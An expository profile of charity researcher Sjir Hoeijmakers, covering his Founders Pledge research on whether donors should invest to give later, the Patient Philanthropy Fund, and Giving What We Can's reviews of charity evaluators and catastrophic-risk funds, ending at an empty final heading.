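# Sjir Hoeijmakers on choosing causes and evaluating charity evaluators

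## Early work and the question of whether to give now or later

Sjir Hoeijmakers is a charity researcher from the Netherlands and, since November 2024, the chief executive of Giving What We Can (GWWC). GWWC promotes the 10% Pledge, a lifelong commitment to give a tenth of one's income wherever the giver thinks it can do the most good. Before becoming chief executive, he spent several years on research for donors, including a long investigation of whether they should give their money now or invest it and give more later.

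GWWC and his previous employer, Founders Pledge, both work on effective giving, which means donating where the evidence and reasoning suggest each dollar does the most good. The idea belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible and then do it. GWWC is aimed at anyone with an income, while Founders Pledge works with technology entrepreneurs. According to Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge — General Support (2020)*, these entrepreneurs pledge a chosen share of their present or future liquid wealth and get advice on where to give it. In 2025 Founders Pledge directed $196 million to its own high-impact recommendations.

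Hoeijmakers has a master's degree from Tilburg University in operations research, the mathematics of making decisions under constraints, according to an older biography from Giving What We Can (GWWC). In *Sjir Hoeijmakers*, a short profile on the effective altruism website, he recalls leaving college unsure what to do, asking Google how to make the world a happier place, and finding a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer. He began with a trial pledge of 5% of his income for six months. Early in his career, he independently helped Dutch municipalities set up experiments with elements of a universal basic income, and crowdfunded his own income to do so. He also co-founded Effective Altruism Netherlands. He was a senior researcher at Founders Pledge, where he worked on subjects from women's empowerment to subjective well-being, and joined GWWC as director of research in August 2022, according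 to his current GWWC staff biography, *Sjir Hoeijmakers*.

### The July 2020 post

In January, Founders Pledge (2020) announced that it was considering a long-term fund for its members. The fund would keep contributions invested, possibly for centuries, until a giving opportunity was clearly better than continuing to invest. The idea came largely from work by Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, and from a forum discussion that the philosopher William MacAskill had started. That July, in *The case for investing to give later*, Hoeijmakers (2020) listed the factors that affect the decision and gave rough estimates for them. He wrote in a personal capacity and asked mainly for corrections, since he had "hardly spent any time" on most of the estimates.

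Hoeijmakers used "investing to give" to mean investing money now in order to donate it, with the returns, later. He considered a single donor with less than $100 million who cannot coordinate with others and must choose between spending this year and investing for the next few years. How fast all like-minded donors together should spend is a separate question, and he warned that his answer might not hold if many of them started to wait.

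Donors who wait can invest their money and may have more to give later. Global shares returned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2019, and Hoeijmakers supposed that a skilled investor willing to take more risk could expect 7%. He weighed this growth against two risks. The first was losing the money to war, theft, taxation or a global catastrophe. He put this risk between about 0.1% a year, adapted from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of existential risk, and 4%, the rate at which American nonprofits close. The second was that the donor's values would change. Scattered data on people in effective altruism suggested that about 10% a year drift away, but Hoeijmakers thought a committed donor could reduce this risk to 2% a year with a suitable legal vehicle and a board of trustees.

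Next he asked whether good opportunities would still exist later. GiveWell, which recommends charities mainly in global health, estimated in both 2012 and 2019 that its cheapest way of saving a life, bednets against malaria, cost $2,300 per life saved. Hoeijmakers concluded that the cost of helping people was rising slowly, if at all. He also considered the common argument that the benefits of a health grant compound on their own, because a healthier person earns more and passes on the gain. Following Trammell, he answered that such gains soon spread out and people consume part of them, so they eventually grow no faster than the world economy.

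For longtermists, who hold that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, the issue is whether the present is an unusually influential time. Hoeijmakers left the larger debate open, but he observed that most arguments for a special time concern the whole century or the next few centuries. He therefore assumed that the next few years would be much like 2020 in this respect, an assumption that has held up less well than his others.

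The most important factor was exogenous learning, the knowledge about better giving opportunities that arrives over time whether or not the donor pays for it. Donors can also learn by funding research, but that means spending money now. Hoeijmakers expected a great deal of free knowledge in longtermist giving because the field was so new. He guessed that fewer than 200 people worked full time on its central questions. One commenter disliked the spirit of this and said that Hoeijmakers was in effect calculating the optimal degree of free riding. Another replied that if everyone else spends too much now and too little later, a donor who waits increases the total good without taking anything from anyone. Both have a point. Somebody must fund the research, so the argument for waiting works only at the margin, for a donor whose waiting doesn't slow that research down.

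Combining the factors, Hoeijmakers estimated that a longtermist donor would multiply the impact of a sum by about 1.01 after one year and by much more than 10 after ten. The ten-year figure is far higher than the 1.10 produced by compounding 1.01 ten times because the growth rate is uncertain. If a donor thinks impact is equally likely to grow at 0% or 10% a year, the expected multiplier after ten years is 1.80, the average of 1.00 and 2.59. A certain 5% would give only 1.63. The uncertain case has the higher average because the high-growth outcome exceeds 1.63 by more than the low-growth outcome falls short of it.

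This effect occurs only if the unknown rate persists from year to year. If 0% or 10% were picked at random each year, the expected multiplier would fall back to 1.63. When the spread of possible rates is wide, the result depends on a few extreme samples. Hoeijmakers reported that rerunning his simulation, which was limited to 5,000 samples, gave ten-year averages from 13 to 13,000. A commenter worked through the percentiles and pointed out that, in this version, the donor who invests has a smaller impact more than half the time.

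### Mary's $1 million

The finished research appeared that October as Founders Pledge's *Investing to give report* (2020). Founders Pledge credits Hoeijmakers with leading the research, but the report gives the organisation's position and not only his. It reduced the problem to one fictional member, Mary, who has $1 million, cares about people regardless of when they live, and will accept a high chance of failure for a large enough prize. She can give today, or put the money in index funds for ten years and then give to the best opportunity that Founders Pledge can find. The model is a single multiplication:

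impact of giving in 10 years = impact of giving today × financial returns × persistence × change in cost-effectiveness

Persistence is the extent to which the money still exists and still goes to high-impact work. The last factor compares the best opportunities Founders Pledge could find and fund in ten years with the best it could find in 2020. Exogenous learning raises this factor, while competition from other funders lowers it.

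The rates in the July post show how these factors combine, though the report used its own estimates. A 5% real return over ten years multiplies the money by 1.63, and losing 2% a year to drift multiplies it by 0.82. Together they multiply it by 1.33, so Mary comes out ahead by investing unless the best opportunities become at least a quarter less cost-effective. Ordinary market growth therefore makes investing more likely to be the better choice, and Founders Pledge named financial returns as the main reason it is better in most cases.

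Founders Pledge estimated a 70% probability that Mary would do more good by investing her money than by giving it today. On average, it expected investing to do nine times as much good. The 90% credible interval, the range estimated to have a 90% chance of containing the true ratio, ran from 0.1 to nearly 40.

An average of 9 is easy to misread as a typical outcome. Here is an invented distribution, not the report's own, that roughly matches its headline numbers:

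| Probability | Impact ratio | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 2 | 1.20 |
| 8% | 20 | 1.60 |
| 2% | 300 | 6.00 |
| | | **about 9** |

Investing beats giving now 70% of the time here, and it typically doubles the result. But two-thirds of the average of 9 comes from a 2% chance of an outcome of 300. If that outcome were 20 instead, the average would fall to 3.3, but investing would still win 70% of the time. A donor can therefore accept the 70% estimate without accepting the average of 9.

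Learning was the main thing that could produce such extreme outcomes. Founders Pledge surveyed experts on how the best longtermist opportunities would change over ten years, and many saw a meaningful chance that cost-effectiveness would improve more than tenfold. Not all of them agreed, and Founders Pledge acknowledged important limitations in the survey's method and sample. It also thought cost-effectiveness could somewhat plausibly fall, because new money might arrive faster than new ideas. The estimate for learning was therefore the most influential input and also the least certain. It came from opinion, whereas the case for financial returns drew on a century of market data.

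The results for other aims fit this reading. For a donor who wants to help people alive today, Founders Pledge estimated an expected ratio of 2.1 and a 50% chance that investing does more good than giving now, with a somewhat larger upside for investing. Development economists have studied poverty and health for decades, so there is less left to learn by waiting. For reducing animal suffering, the expected ratio was 4.2 and the chance that investing does more good was 60%.

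Founders Pledge cautioned that the model behind the animal figure left out what it called investment-like giving, meaning grants whose main effect is to make more money or people available later for the best opportunities of that time. The plainest example is persuading a like-minded person to invest money to give later when they would otherwise have given nothing. Such grants can compound like an investment, and they also benefit from what people learn in the meantime. Founders Pledge expected them to be plentiful in animal welfare, which strengthens the case for giving now in that area. It accepted that they might match or beat investing for longtermists too.

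The example also leaves out an advantage of waiting. Mary must give in year ten, whereas a real investor can give in any year. Investing keeps open all the later options that giving now would close off, and gives up only the option to give now. An investor can therefore follow what the report, citing MacAskill, called a "watch then pounce" strategy, holding the money until an unusually good opportunity appears. This can be worthwhile even if opportunities get worse on average. The advantage shrinks as more people use the strategy, since one moderately sized fund can capture most of the value.

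Founders Pledge called investing to give "very promising" for long-term donors, recommended that its members at least consider it as part of what they do, and took the findings as a strong argument for setting up a fund. It did not claim to have shown that investing beats giving. These conclusions are much milder than a ratio of 9 would suggest, and they seem about right given where the 9 comes from.

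### What the critics said

Hoeijmakers changed several numbers in response to comments on the July post. One commenter suggested that 1% was a more realistic annual risk of losing the money than his 0.2%, because many upheavals short of extinction could destroy savings or property rights. Hoeijmakers largely agreed and revised the model. He also raised his original estimate for value drift, 0.5% a year, after a forum user called MichaelA questioned it.

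The most damaging objection was that Hoeijmakers had drawn investment returns and diminishing returns as separate random variables, when in reality they move together. If the money held by effective altruists grows explosively, it becomes a large share of all funding in the small fields they favour, and each further dollar there does less. Drawing the two separately produces scenarios in which the funds grow explosively but the value of the next dollar barely falls. According to the commenter who raised the objection, those scenarios dominated the result. Hoeijmakers posted no direct reply in the thread. In its October report, Founders Pledge did consider correlations among its key factors, and judged them too weak to change the conclusion. That may be true of whether the ratio exceeds 1, but the objection applies much more strongly to the size of the average, which depends on the extreme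 outcomes that a correlation would reduce.

Hoeijmakers did answer a simpler version of the point. Another reader asked what would happen if the pool of effective altruist money grew by 50% in five years. He doubled his allowance for diminishing returns, but noted that GiveWell's charities had absorbed large sums for years with little loss of cost-effectiveness. The response was that GiveWell's charities are an extreme case, because they sit inside a vast pool of aid spending, whereas effective altruists supply a large part of the money in animal welfare and AI risk. Later growth in funding favoured the critics. *Is effective altruism growing*, a later count of committed funds, estimated that they had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021. At that rate, a pool grows by 50% in under a year and a half. The count led its author to update slightly in favour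 of giving now.

Several people thought a 7% real return was optimistic. One pointed out that world output had grown by 3.5% a year since 1960, that a fund which outgrows the economy for centuries ends up owning it, and that 2–4% was a reasonable expectation for a fund meant to last. A professional investor argued that the return on safe assets had fallen by about three percentage points, which lowered the forecast for shares from 5% to 2%. Over ten years, money grows by a factor of 1.22 at 2% and 1.97 at 7%. Hoeijmakers replied to one such query that he used 5% for index funds and 7% for investing more generally. The October report assumed index funds throughout. Another commenter defended fast growth, arguing that a fund can reassess every year and would have to grow a lot before it was even as large as the Gates Foundation.

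The investor also asked about exogenous learning, which was set at 9.3% a year in the July model without explanation. This matters more than the disagreement over returns, because without the learning term the one-year multiplier would fall from 1.01 to about 0.92 (1.01 / 1.093), and the model would have favoured giving now, at least over a single year.

Movement-building was the other serious challenge. In *Movement building and investing to give later*, abergal (2020) argued that the share of people who hold longtermist values may matter as much as the share of wealth that longtermists control. These values may spread only slowly, from person to person, so money saved for later could not make up for the lost years of spreading them. When a commenter made the same argument under his post, Hoeijmakers agreed in principle, but replied that new recruits might spend what they have, which would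 stop the compounding, whereas encouraging people to invest would keep it going more reliably. That reply is fair, but only if money is the thing to be compounded. The commenter had said that it would be nice if key political figures were longtermists but saw no obvious way to bring that about by spending money, and the model does not account for gains of that kind.

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

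Founders Pledge launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund on 27 October 2021. In *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*, Hoeijmakers (2021) described it as a vehicle that invests to give for the sake of the long-term future. He had led its creation, and he joined its first management committee alongside Trammell, the investor Luke Ding and Max Daniel, then at the Forethought Foundation. The fund started with $1 million, and Founders Pledge's *Introducing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* lists Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the backers who provided it. Contributions go into a low-fee global share index. Once the fund reaches $10 million, it may widen its investments, for example into private companies. It is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it holds at least $10 million by then. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that Trammell expected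 the fund to do most good when there was "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

The fund is still small. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* puts the amount invested at about $3.2 million. With no new donations and a 7% return, the fund would take about 17 years to reach $10 million. The committee has not yet made a major grant, but each year it makes one token grant, worth less than 1% of the fund, to keep in practice: $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in September 2025.

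The 2025 grant went to METR, a group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Founders Pledge said the work would inform decisions about timing in AI safety. This is the nearest the fund has come to addressing short AI timelines, the view that transformative AI is only a few years off. If that view is right, we can't assume that the next few years will resemble the last few, and a longtermist has far less time to compound anything. In a comment on the July post, a reader named Imma asked Hoeijmakers for a follow-up on AI timelines and other subjects. He replied that the full report dealt with some of her suggestions, but didn't say which. He appears to have published nothing since on what short timelines mean for the fund or for the argument behind it.

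Founders Pledge, where Hoeijmakers used to work, published *How the Patient Philanthropy and Global Catastrophic Risks Funds work together*, which advises donors to prefer the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which spends as it goes, if they think the major threats are near and that work today can reduce them. One hypothetical donor, who worries that transformative AI will arrive soon, gives that fund 80% and the patient fund 20%. Another, who expects powerful AI to arrive as a surprise and look nothing like current systems, does the reverse. Founders Pledge's more recent *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* warns that advanced AI is arriving sooner than expected, but describes the patient fund as holding its money for a moment that "may be decades away".

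The two statements are compatible only if the patient fund is insurance against being wrong about AI, or if it is prepared to spend much sooner than its description implies. Short timelines don't automatically favour giving now. According to a participant in a conversation published by Manifund, MacAskill has recently argued that large donors should invest in shares and hold their money until an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. This is a version of "watch then pounce" that specifies when to spend, and it would require the fund's committee to decide in advance what to watch for.

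## Checking the charity evaluators: reasons, method and results

When Hoeijmakers became GWWC's director of research in 2022, GWWC recommended charities to its members without investigating any itself. It relied on evaluators, its term for both organisations that research charities and funds that choose grants for donors. It chose the evaluators largely by reputation and by whether their stated approach suited its donors.

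Most of the field was in the same position. In a post that November, Giving What We Can (2022) counted more than 40 organisations and projects in effective giving. Over 25 of them only raised money and did no research. These fundraisers relied mainly on recommendations from three evaluators: GiveWell, Founders Pledge, and Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), which recommends charities that help animals and also makes grants. They had little basis for choosing among the three beyond reputation, personal impressions and habit, so a mistake by one evaluator could misdirect money raised by many groups. GWWC's research team, then two people, proposed to review the evaluators, publish its findings and promote those that met its standard.

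A reader named Hendrik asked where this would end, since somebody would then have to evaluate GWWC. Hoeijmakers replied that the same objection applies to the first layer of evaluators, because charities already report on their own results. He said each layer has to add enough value to justify itself. He thought a second layer now did, but a third would not while at most one organisation was working on the second. He also didn't want GWWC to do this work alone forever, or fundraisers to follow it without question. This is a good answer about where to put the next researcher, but it doesn't help donors judge how far to trust GWWC. They can use the published reports for that, along with the reviewed organisations' replies, some of which are unusually candid.

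### How a review works

For the 2023 round, the team surveyed 16 fundraising organisations, looked at where GWWC's donors already gave, and chose two evaluators in each of three cause areas. In 2024 the team also considered how likely it was to reach a defensible conclusion in the time available. This criterion is practical, but it favours evaluators whose work is easy to check.

Giving What We Can begins each review with a general list of questions, which it uses to request documents. From the documents it works out the "cruxes", the questions whose answers would change its decision. For one animal fund, a crux was whether the grading of applications tracked marginal cost-effectiveness, the good done by the next dollar given. The evaluator comments on the cruxes, and the team sometimes revises them. The team then investigates, sharing its thinking along the way, until it can justify a decision.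 In 2024 outside experts commented on the cruxes and again on the draft findings. The team also reads a few grants or cost-effectiveness models closely, especially for grants near the cut-off, which best show what an extra donation would pay for.

Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) guiding principles are usefulness, justifiability and transparency, which it puts ahead of covering everything or treating every evaluator identically. In *Evaluating Evaluators 2024*, GWWC researcher Aidan Whitfield (2024) explains that a new evaluator has to compete with any that GWWC already relies on in the same cause area. If there is none, the new evaluator must plausibly offer some of the best options for donors who share its worldview. GWWC at first asked whether an evaluator reliably found the most cost-effective opportunities. External reviewers objected that nobody could claim that, so GWWC now asks whether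 it knows of a clearly better alternative.

These are quick reviews. Each took about 10 researcher-days in 2023 (two people working for a week) and in 2024 (one person working for two weeks), according to Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* and *Our 2024 evaluations of evaluators*. The figure rose to about 20 days in 2025, according to *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators*. Planning and correspondence took up much of that time. The team had little specialist knowledge of the fields it was judging, and it had conflicts of interest that are hard to avoid in so small a field. For example, GWWC and ACE both received money from Open Philanthropy.

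GWWC doesn't claim to rank charities, and ten days wouldn't be enough to do so. When it declines to recommend an evaluator's choices, it means it cannot justify relying on the process that produced them. The charities themselves may be as good as the ones it recommends, or better, which a donor who sees only the final list could easily miss. In 2023 it expected donors to increase their impact much more by moving from a random animal charity to any ACE recommendation than by moving from an ACE recommendation to GWWC's own choices.

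### Animal welfare in 2023

Hoeijmakers (2023) announced the first results on 22 November in *GWWC's evaluations of evaluators*. In animal welfare, GWWC recommended the EA Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to projects across the field. It judged the fund's recent marginal grants to be good enough, expected it to have room for more money, and knew of no clearly better option. It also found significant weaknesses in the reasoning behind some grants.

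GWWC declined to rely on ACE's list of recommended charities because ACE's process did not measure marginal cost-effectiveness well enough. One commenter traced the problem to ACE's scores for the scale of a campaign, which ran from 1 to 7. The highest score was therefore only seven times the lowest, even though one campaign can affect thousands of times as many animals as another. The commenter suggested entering the number of animals instead, which would turn the existing scores into rough estimates of impact. GWWC also thought that ACE's Movement Grants, a programme for smaller and newer projects, was slightly weaker than the Animal Welfare Fund.

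GWWC nevertheless recommended one programme from the list of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE), The Humane League's campaigns to make companies improve the lives of chickens. ACE had assessed the group's recent work as highly cost-effective in *The Humane League* (2023). GWWC also relied on a 2018 evaluation by Founders Pledge, a 2019 review of such campaigns by the research group Rethink Priorities, and a referral from Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the area. It had not done its own investigation of the charity, and it expected the current campaigns to be much less cost-effective than those of 2016 and 2017, which the two older reports covered. It planned to give half of its new animal fund to The Humane League and half to the Animal Welfare Fund.

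In a comment on Giving What We Can's (GWWC's) results post, a reader named James asked why, if the Animal Welfare Fund was a good judge of grants, it shouldn't get all the money and support the league when that was the best use. He doubted that many experienced advocates would name the league as one of the two best places for the next dollar. GWWC had also sought further information on only three of ACE's 11 recommended charities. James worried that GWWC was favoring certainty of some impact over the greatest expected impact, which he called measurability bias.

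Hoeijmakers agreed that there was "some implicit measurability bias". GWWC recommended the league largely because enough evidence about it was already available, and other charities on ACE's list might have been at least as cost-effective. He called this "a bullet worth biting". GWWC had no capacity to investigate charities one by one, so it could recommend either the Animal Welfare Fund alone or the fund and the league together. He denied that GWWC preferred certainty to expected impact, since the league was still one of its two best guesses for doing the most good. He also argued that some donors trust grantmakers' private judgement less and would reasonably want an option backed by public evidence.

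That last argument is the best defence of the decision. Certainty does differ from available evidence, but a charity without earlier reports still had no chance of being chosen. Taken together, the four pieces of evidence were also weaker than they look. Hoeijmakers said the two older reports counted for much less than the recommendations from ACE and Open Philanthropy. Yet GWWC had just declined to rely on ACE's process, and it had never reviewed Open Philanthropy. GWWC had asked Open Philanthropy only whether the league was cost-effective at the margin, not whether it was the best option.

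In a friendly but firm reply in the same thread, ACE said it was disappointed that GWWC had chosen only one of its charities, and that it did not regard the league as better than the others. It would have liked to submit material on more than three charities, and to have more time, since the review coincided with its own annual decisions. ACE thought GWWC was underestimating how hard it is to work out the value of a marginal dollar; it had tried rough quantitative models in earlier years and given them up. It also defended supporting a range of approaches, because the evidence is poor and different methods reinforce one another. It argued that concentrating money on the charities with the most convincing short-term case could mean missing some pivotal work, for the same reason that had worried James.

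### What changed in 2024

A year later, Whitfield and Hoeijmakers (2024), in *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators*, reported that GWWC would recommend ACE's Movement Grants. ACE had changed much of what the first review criticised. It had previously limited each grant to $50,000 and each organisation to $150,000 over its lifetime, and it tended to give many applicants part of what they needed. Whitfield compared the two years:

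| Movement Grants | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | about 200 | 324 |
| Share of applicants funded | about 25% | about 10% |
| Share of those grants funded in full | about 10% | 70% |
| Share of money going to sub-Saharan Africa | 33% | 8% |

The last row concerns GWWC's complaint that ACE gave too much weight to places with little animal advocacy, and so backed small local projects with no clear way to grow. Whitfield tested this in three ways. He looked at ACE's scoring model, where a country's neglectedness made up 13% of a score that counted for 25% of the total, or about 3% overall. He compared each region's share of the money in each year. He also read ACE's reasoning for three grants, in Thailand, Hungary and Ghana, and found that each had a clear plan and convincing potential to grow. He considered the quality of the grants and the reasoning behind them the best evidence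 of improvement, and the regional shares weak to moderate evidence.

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) had defended regional grants in 2023, but its grants manager told Whitfield that ACE may have favoured places where the movement had less room to grow. In its reply to the 2024 results, ACE said it had made several adjustments after reflecting on GWWC's first review. The project therefore changed how an evaluator spends its money. It is harder to say whether animals are better off as a result, because GWWC judged the grants by its own view of good grantmaking, not by later results.

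The case for Movement Grants was weak in two places. First, Whitfield remained concerned about how ACE accounted for scope, meaning how many animals a project affects and by how much. He didn't count this heavily against Movement Grants because the Animal Welfare Fund had similar faults. GWWC's 2023 review had found that the fund didn't directly compare grants to calibrate its scores. Second, comparing Movement Grants with the fund set a standard only as demanding as the fund itself, and the comparison used the fund as it had been a year earlier.

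The other was room for more money. GWWC wanted to be confident that the programme, which gave out just over $1 million in 2024, could use another $500,000 well. ACE described how it would have spent a further $200,000 to $300,000, and Whitfield thought those projects looked competitive with the ones it had funded. Beyond that amount, he relied on expecting more good applicants to come forward.

In the same round GWWC stopped recommending The Humane League, but stressed that it had not lowered its opinion of the league's work. The evidence had aged, neither of GWWC's two recommended funds publishes charity recommendations, and with two options in animal welfare it saw less reason to make an exception. It kept the Animal Welfare Fund without a new review because it expects a grantmaker's methods to change more slowly than a single charity's programmes. These reasons are consistent with those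 of 2023, when GWWC wanted a second option and the league was the only one it could justify. But the league gained and lost its place largely because of what else was on the list, which is hard to explain to a charity or its donors.

GWWC also declined, for the second time, to rely on the charity recommendations of Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE). ACE had improved its estimates, but GWWC wasn't convinced that they influenced the final decisions enough, and thought that ACE mostly judged what charities were already doing instead of what extra money would fund. ACE replied that new money usually expands existing programmes, and that GWWC seemed to have judged its published reviews more than its internal decisions. ACE has the equivalent of 5.5 full-time staff on evaluations, compared with about 39 researchers at GiveWell. It doubted that any evaluator recommending whole animal charities could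 compete, on GWWC's criteria, with a fund that makes grants for specific projects.

A fund can pay for only the best project at an organisation, while a recommendation of the whole organisation also covers its weaker work. GWWC suggested that ACE recommend particular programmes. ACE agreed to consider it, but pointed out that a charity receiving money for one programme can move its own unrestricted money elsewhere, which would cancel some of the gain.

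### Global health

GiveWell has been the standard in global health. GWWC's 2023 review found GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses even-handed, with generally minor errors of substance, although GiveWell often explained its reasoning poorly. The team was struck by how much depended on subjective judgement, such as how to compare saving a life with improving one. They thought reasonable people could disagree with some of GiveWell's choices, but they continued to rely on GiveWell.

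In 2024 GWWC reviewed the Global Health and Development Fund at Founders Pledge, Hoeijmakers' former employer, and decided not to recommend it. The fund's threshold was for a grant to do at least ten times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. GWWC checked three grants and found errors and weakly justified inputs that could bring the estimates below that threshold. The senior researcher who ran the fund had also left, and GWWC saw too little internal review to be sure the fund would maintain its standards.

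Matt Lerner, research director at Founders Pledge, called the review "very thorough" in the comments on Whitfield and Hoeijmakers' post, but doubted that anyone except GiveWell could pass it. He argued that some errors were worth tolerating because the fund makes many urgent grants of $50,000 to $200,000 to young organisations, and making its estimates more precise would leave less time to find the next promising group. Rosie Bettle, the researcher who had left, accepted that most or all of the mistakes were hers. She asked why three rough early models should count for more than what happened afterwards, since GiveWell had later funded some of the same organisations and she knew of no clear failures, though many grants were too recent to judge.

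Whitfield answered that GWWC would accept rough models if they used cautious assumptions. The fund only made grants that its models placed above the threshold, so errors in the models affected its decisions, and he had found too many errors in three checks. Several of the successes were charities started by the same incubator, and there might not be many more of them for new money to support.

Another commenter, Jason, explained why tolerating errors can do more harm than it seems. Suppose 100 projects are all worth 10 units, and a hasty evaluator's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 3. If it funds the 16 projects that score highest, they will appear to be worth about 14.6 on average, although they are no better than the rest. Karthik Tadepalli replied that the problem shrinks when projects differ in value. If their true values also had a standard deviation of 3, the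 chosen 16 would appear to be worth about 16 on average and really be worth about 13, so the evaluator would overstate its results but still choose well. It is unknown which case better describes Founders Pledge. Either way, even an honest analyst will tend to overrate the grants they fund, because projects they underrate are less likely to get funded.

The burden of proof also differed between the two reviews of funds that year. GWWC added Movement Grants because it could find no justifiable difference from the Animal Welfare Fund. It turned down the Founders Pledge fund because it could not justify the claim that the fund matched GiveWell, though it said the fund might. The decisions are defensible, since GWWC had found specific improvements at Movement Grants and specific errors at the Founders Pledge fund, but it is much harder for a fund to show that it matches GiveWell than to be hard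 to distinguish from a small animal welfare fund.

The Happier Lives Institute, which judges charities by how much they improve people's wellbeing, faced the same obstacle. GWWC began reviewing it in 2023 but stopped because finishing was not worth the resources at that stage. In 2025 it completed a review and decided not to rely on the institute yet. Giving What We Can (2025) called this "an unusually difficult decision" and praised the institute for its openness and for finding problems in GiveWell's deworming analysis.

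The institute's top charities treat depression with talking therapy, and its older model rated them well above the Against Malaria Foundation, a GiveWell top charity that provides bednets, on improving lives. In a test that counted heavily, GWWC put assumptions from the institute's 2024 analysis of Taimaka, a charity that treats malnutrition, into the institute's 2022 model of the malaria charity. The estimate for bednets rose to about the level of the therapy charities. This is a strong test because a donor can be troubled by the result without accepting any of GiveWell's values. GWWC was also concerned that few people attended sessions at one recommended charity, Friendship Bench, and that the charity's own monitoring showed much smaller effects than the wider research on therapy.

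The institute agreed that its assumptions were inconsistent and promised to revisit them. But it called the comparison "apples to oranges", because studies measure therapy's effect on wellbeing directly, while estimating the effect of bednets involves uncertain steps, such as working out how much happiness a small, lasting rise in income brings. That is a fair reason not to conclude that bednets are equally good at improving lives, and GWWC itself called the estimate highly uncertain. But it doesn't address the narrower criticism that the institute's estimate for bednets depended heavily on which of its own assumptions it used in its model.

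GWWC also reviewed GiveWell again in 2025, checking one top charity programme, which provides vitamin A supplements, and two marginal grants. It found that GiveWell had maintained its standards. GiveWell remained the only evaluator GWWC relied on in global health.

Hoeijmakers' part in the work became smaller, or at least less visible, after he became chief executive in November 2024. He co-wrote that month's summary, but Whitfield wrote the full report on Movement Grants and answered the critics. In 2025 the Happier Lives Institute thanked "Aidan and the Giving What We Can (GWWC) team", and it is unclear what Hoeijmakers contributed. Whitfield had planned to review the Animal Welfare Fund again in 2025, but that year's round covered only global health. GWWC then listed the fund and two catastrophic-risk funds among its next priorities, but it does not appear to have published a 2026 round.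 GWWC's recommendation of the Animal Welfare Fund, and the comparison that got Movement Grants onto the list, therefore still seem to depend on about ten days of work in 2023.

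## Funds for AI and other catastrophic risks, and choosing between causes

In November 2023, alongside its first animal and health reviews, GWWC reviewed two funds that make grants to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those from advanced AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war. It recommended both, and for almost three years it divided donors' money equally between them. In 2026 both funds announced they were closing. GWWC's method was harder to apply to these funds than in its other reviews, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant has prevented.

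### The two funds

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, took applications from anyone. According to EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000. Many went to individuals or to projects that had barely started. One of its AI grants was $6,000 for a month-long review of research on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Another was $62,150 to test debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. Both are listed in Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund*.

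Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, opened its Longtermism Fund in August 2022 and renamed it the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. The fund made fewer and larger grants, mostly to established organisations, and preferred work that ordinary donors could understand. In 2024, Longview reported giving $733,000 to six European civil society groups for work on the EU's AI Act, and $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service to place technical experts in government.

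GWWC chose the Long-Term Future Fund partly because GWWC donors gave more to it than to other funds in this area. It chose Longview partly because six of the 16 fundraising organisations it surveyed said they might rely on Longview after a good review.

### What the reviews found

In *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, GWWC researcher Michael Townsend (2023) reviewed the fund with extensive input from Hoeijmakers. Other donors would have paid for many of the fund's grants anyway, and in those cases the real effect of a donation is whatever those donors fund instead. Townsend therefore looked at Longview's other grantmaking and its coordination with other funders, as well as the fund's own grants. He saw some private information on every grant the fund had made, nearly the full reasoning for several of them, and some or all of the reasoning for six other Longview grants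 or investigations.

One grant was for a technical project that another funder had referred. Longview consulted two well-qualified independent advisers and made some of the money conditional on the first year's performance. Townsend looked for missing considerations and bad inferences and found no significant ones. But GWWC had no direct experience with the subject, so he could say only that the reasoning appeared logical and reasonably complete.

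Another grant, several years old, went to an organisation that GWWC knew. Longview had written down the case against the grant and had forecast how the organisation would do. Townsend checked the forecasts against public information and found that the organisation had met or exceeded them. This was the closest he came to a measured result, but it was a single grant, and an organisation can meet such forecasts without reducing any risk.

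Overall, Townsend thought Longview's processes were solid and its grants were plausibly highly cost-effective. But he found some investigations much thinner than others, and at least one barely discussed how large the grant should be. He saw only one case in which Longview had considered a grant thoroughly and then not funded it, which is a real gap because much of a grantmaker's skill lies in deciding what to turn down.

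Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of room for more money. But the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and was slow to answer applicants, which GWWC blamed on rapid growth. One of the fund's managers wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. The manager also reported that between January 2022 and April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for a response, and a small number waited much longer.

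Townsend thought Longview's fund had less to improve in its processes, but he did not conclude that it made better grants. The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would pay for, and a quick decision on one of those can be worth more than a careful decision on a project with other backers. GWWC found no justifiable reason to prefer either fund for additional donations and expected both to use more money well, so its new Risks and Resilience Fund gave half to each.

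Townsend explained that he had to judge processes and sample grants instead of results because experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant did good or harm, much of the work is new, and there are no agreed measures of success. A malaria charity can at least count the nets it hands out and draw on trials of how many deaths nets prevent. Checking a funder's reasoning is a sensible substitute and can rule out careless funders, but it cannot show whether a careful funder's view of AI is right.

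### How independent the reviews were

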